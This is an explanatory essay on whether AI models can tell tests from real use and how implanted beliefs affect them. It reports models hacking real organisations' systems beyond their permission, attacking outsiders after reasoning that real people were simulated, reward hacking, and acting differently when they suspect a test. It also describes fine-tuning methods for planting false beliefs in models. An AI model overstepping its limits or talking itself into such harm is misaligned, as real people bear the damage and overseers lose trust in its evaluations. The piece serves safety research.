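As far as anyone knows, no current AI system has faced a revolution in physics, so the evidence about how one would respond is indirect. The closest case researchers can study is a model's belief about whether its surroundings are real. A language model may be dealing with real people and computers, or it may be in a test where software simulates them. Finding out which is true, like a discovery in physics, would improve the model's predictions of what its actions will cause but give it no reason to change its goals.

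The comparison is loose, because models have read a great deal about tests, and learning that they are in one doesn't force them to rethink what a person is.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, from pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They then applied it to real conversations and to questions from an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random conversation over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that it suspected a test.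 A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it believes its situation is real.

It is less clear how much this internal signal affects what models do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which directly altering the signal changed how models responded to harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that altering it at a single layer made almost no difference to behavior in three models, and suggests that changing behavior requires a stronger alteration across several layers.

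*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a particular marker under evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. The model's belief about its situation clearly controlled its behavior, but only because researchers had trained that connection into it.

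Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment instead let the model form its own opinion, then compared runs in which it said the scenario was real with runs in which it said it was a test. Such a comparison can't show whether the belief or the plan came first. A model that was already going to do something harmful might say it was in a test because this made the plan look acceptable.

### Real systems that models took for a test

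Something like this may have happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that in six of 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

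According to Anthropic's account, the three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered.
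- An internal research model treated everything as simulated for most of its run. Later it concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic warned that this was not a controlled comparison. It saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this reading, the models' values were intact, and they did harm because their developers had given them a false belief.

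A critic on LessWrong objected in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* that we need better ways of thinking about a model's beliefs when it engages in motivated reasoning. A model's belief that nobody is real is a weak excuse if the model holds it because it is convenient. Anthropic later moved some way towards this view. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment issues, one of them motivated reasoning. In September, a longer Anthropic assessment again identified biased reasoning as a recurring problem.

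Motivated reasoning would undermine the standard argument that a good AI keeps acting well after a discovery, because that argument assumes that the AI's probabilities depend only on the evidence. If what the AI wants can also change its probabilities, it could keep all its good values and still harm people if it persuaded itself that they weren't people. Strange new physics would presumably give it more opportunities for such self-deception.

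### Sixteen clarifications

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for an evaluation, and the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, describing them as "personas". The institute then ran a controlled experiment to find out how much the model's belief had mattered.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the model's summary of its work, written just before a key step in the attack. They replaced misleading words with neutral ones and added between 0 and 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. The model then either continued the task for up to 50 turns, with a program supplying simulated replies, or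 answered direct questions about the target. They ran 25 continuations for each number of clarifications tested.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

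An explicit prohibition had a large effect, while 16 clarifications about who was real had no effect that the experiment could detect. We would expect the opposite from a model that held back mainly out of concern for the person.

The result is also hard to fit with the idea that the model has stable, decent values and simply thinks less is at stake in a test. Suppose it values finishing the task at 1 point and counts harming a real person as a loss of 100. If p is the probability that the target is real, the attack is worth

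1 − 100p

which is positive only if p is below 1 per cent. A model that thinks the target is more likely real than not should value the attack at less than −49 points. If Mythos 5 meant what it said when asked, it must have cared much less about the harm than this.

Someone who thinks an AI's values are stable could reply that the model may have believed one thing when asked and another while working. Järviniemi and colleagues mention the related possibility that alignment training carries over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. But values that guide a model only when someone asks about them are shallow in the sense that matters here. The models often seem not to have weighed the harm at all. Depending on the model, they explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they continued the attack.

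Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons when researchers asked it whether the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. One was that independent sources agreed about dates, which is if anything evidence that the world is real. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training favored reasoning that lets a model finish its task, though they call their evidence for this indirect. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 also suggest this, because when the model took reckless actions for a user, its internal activity indicated that it was aware of doing something wrong.

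Other models showed a similar gap, but its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the target was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The experiment has a weakness that is hard to avoid, which is that the continued runs really were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to think it was hurting nobody. Chalmers's argument that a simulated world is still a real one doesn't change this, because the "person" in such a run is only text. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. They don't think the problem affects their main findings about Mythos 5, whose original attack was on real people.

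### Thinking nobody is real, or thinking somebody is watching

Saying that a model believes it is in a test can describe two beliefs with opposite effects. If the model thinks the people around it are simulated, a harmful action may seem harmless, but if it thinks somebody is checking whether it behaves well, it has a reason to be careful.

The same researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the models attacked outsiders.

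| Model | Runs in which it tried to complete an attack on an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fabricated | Main reason it gave when it didn't go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Outside the task or harmful |
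| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra's score is the hardest to interpret because the model usually said, correctly, that the results were fake, and it might have acted differently if it had thought they were real. The attacks were still outside its instructions. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might complete some where attacking is easier.

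The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognizing this kind of test. If they are better at recognizing the test, a model that scores zero here might still attack someone in a situation it believed was real.

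A model that behaves worse when it thinks nobody is real could still do harm in the real world, because it can mistake real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its models show awareness of being in a simulation 0.76 per cent of the time during internal use. At that rate, a million real interactions would include 7,600 in which a model might think nothing it did mattered. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says its surroundings are simulated.

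### Teaching a model false physics

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs about the physical world, usually through synthetic document fine-tuning. They have one language model write thousands of documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, that treat a false claim as fact. Researchers then train another model on these documents, and it often acts as if the claim were true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model holds such beliefs. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 24 false facts, usually one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies would reduce the pull between them to an eighth, when it actually falls to a quarter.

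They looked for three signs of real belief: whether the model used the fact in tasks that only indirectly involved it, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for other things it knew. Plausible falsehoods did well on these tests. Models kept to them through several rounds of debate, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Only stating a fact in the prompt had a much shallower effect. The model used the fact but often gave it up when another model argued against it.

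The model only partly adopted the false law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, the model could identify the law as false. Like Mythos 5, it seemed to believe different things depending on the task.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were generally the hardest to implant. Claims about events after the model's training data ended were easier, and in one test no probe could distinguish them from things the model had learned normally. A newly announced discovery should therefore be easier to implant than a replacement for a textbook law of physics.

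In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to teach one small model to accept any fact stated in a label, instead of training a new model for every claim. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a label stating the fact. One of these facts was that the particle physics laboratory CERN had discovered a "chrono force" that acts only on particles moving faster than 0.9 times the speed of light. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the original model acted on the labelled fact without mentioning the prompt 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent.

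Sutradhar and Roger also tried using such labels to change whether a model thought it was in a test. The labels didn't clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary prompt. The researchers measured only behavior in these trials and don't claim that the model believed the labels.

### What happens to the model's values afterwards?

Neither of these studies of implanted facts measured whether learning false physics changed a model's values. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and they note that many safety applications may require implanting whole belief systems or beliefs about what is right.

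The closest result concerns a belief about whether a behavior is acceptable. Models in training sometimes learn to "reward hack", which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, and this can make them misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this wider misbehavior by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model passed tests of whether it held this belief, in that it spoke well of reward hacking, applied that view to related tasks and defended it in debate.

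They then trained the model on programming problems that it could cheat on. If it had believed that cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat shouldn't have made it worse in other ways. On a combined measure of misalignment, where higher is worse, models that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after this training, while models that had learned to cheat without reading them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A prompt during training that simply described cheating as acceptable worked much better, keeping misalignment about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat.

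Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but have unpredictable effects when they override an old one. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions led models to adopt those opinions once they learned to cheat. So a model can pass every available test of belief even though the belief doesn't guide how later training changes the model. An experiment that teaches a model false physics would have to allow for this.

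Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train several copies of one model on documents reporting a discovery that makes it cheap and easy to copy a mind. The documents would have to omit moral opinions, since the model might learn those directly. Other copies would train on an equally surprising discovery with no moral importance, such as an unexpected moon of Neptune, because training on synthetic documents can by itself change a model's behavior. Jose and Stastny saw this on one of their measures before the model had learned to cheat.

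After checking that the copies held the intended beliefs, the researchers would give all of them three kinds of tasks. In the first kind, the discovery would make no difference, such as deciding whether to report a safety fault that the model's employer wants to hide. If the two groups behaved differently on these tasks, believing in the discovery would probably have changed the model's values. In the second kind, the discovery would change only the best way to achieve a goal, so a model with stable values should change its actions predictably, like the doctor who learned about germs. The third kind would concern copied minds themselves, and the researchers could compare the model's choices with those of people asked to assume the same discovery.

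The researchers would need about 435 independent runs in each group, a manageable number, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in harmful choices from 5 to 10 per cent. Runs of the same trained copy aren't fully independent, so they would also need several copies per group. Jose and Stastny used four or five.

It would be harder to make sure that the models took the tasks seriously. A model that was told about copied minds and then given a chance to mistreat one might well guess that it was in a test. Researchers would have to record what each model believed about both the discovery and its own situation, and they couldn't rely only on what it said. Otherwise they might not be able to tell whether a model behaved well only because it had recognized the test, or badly because it thought nobody was real.
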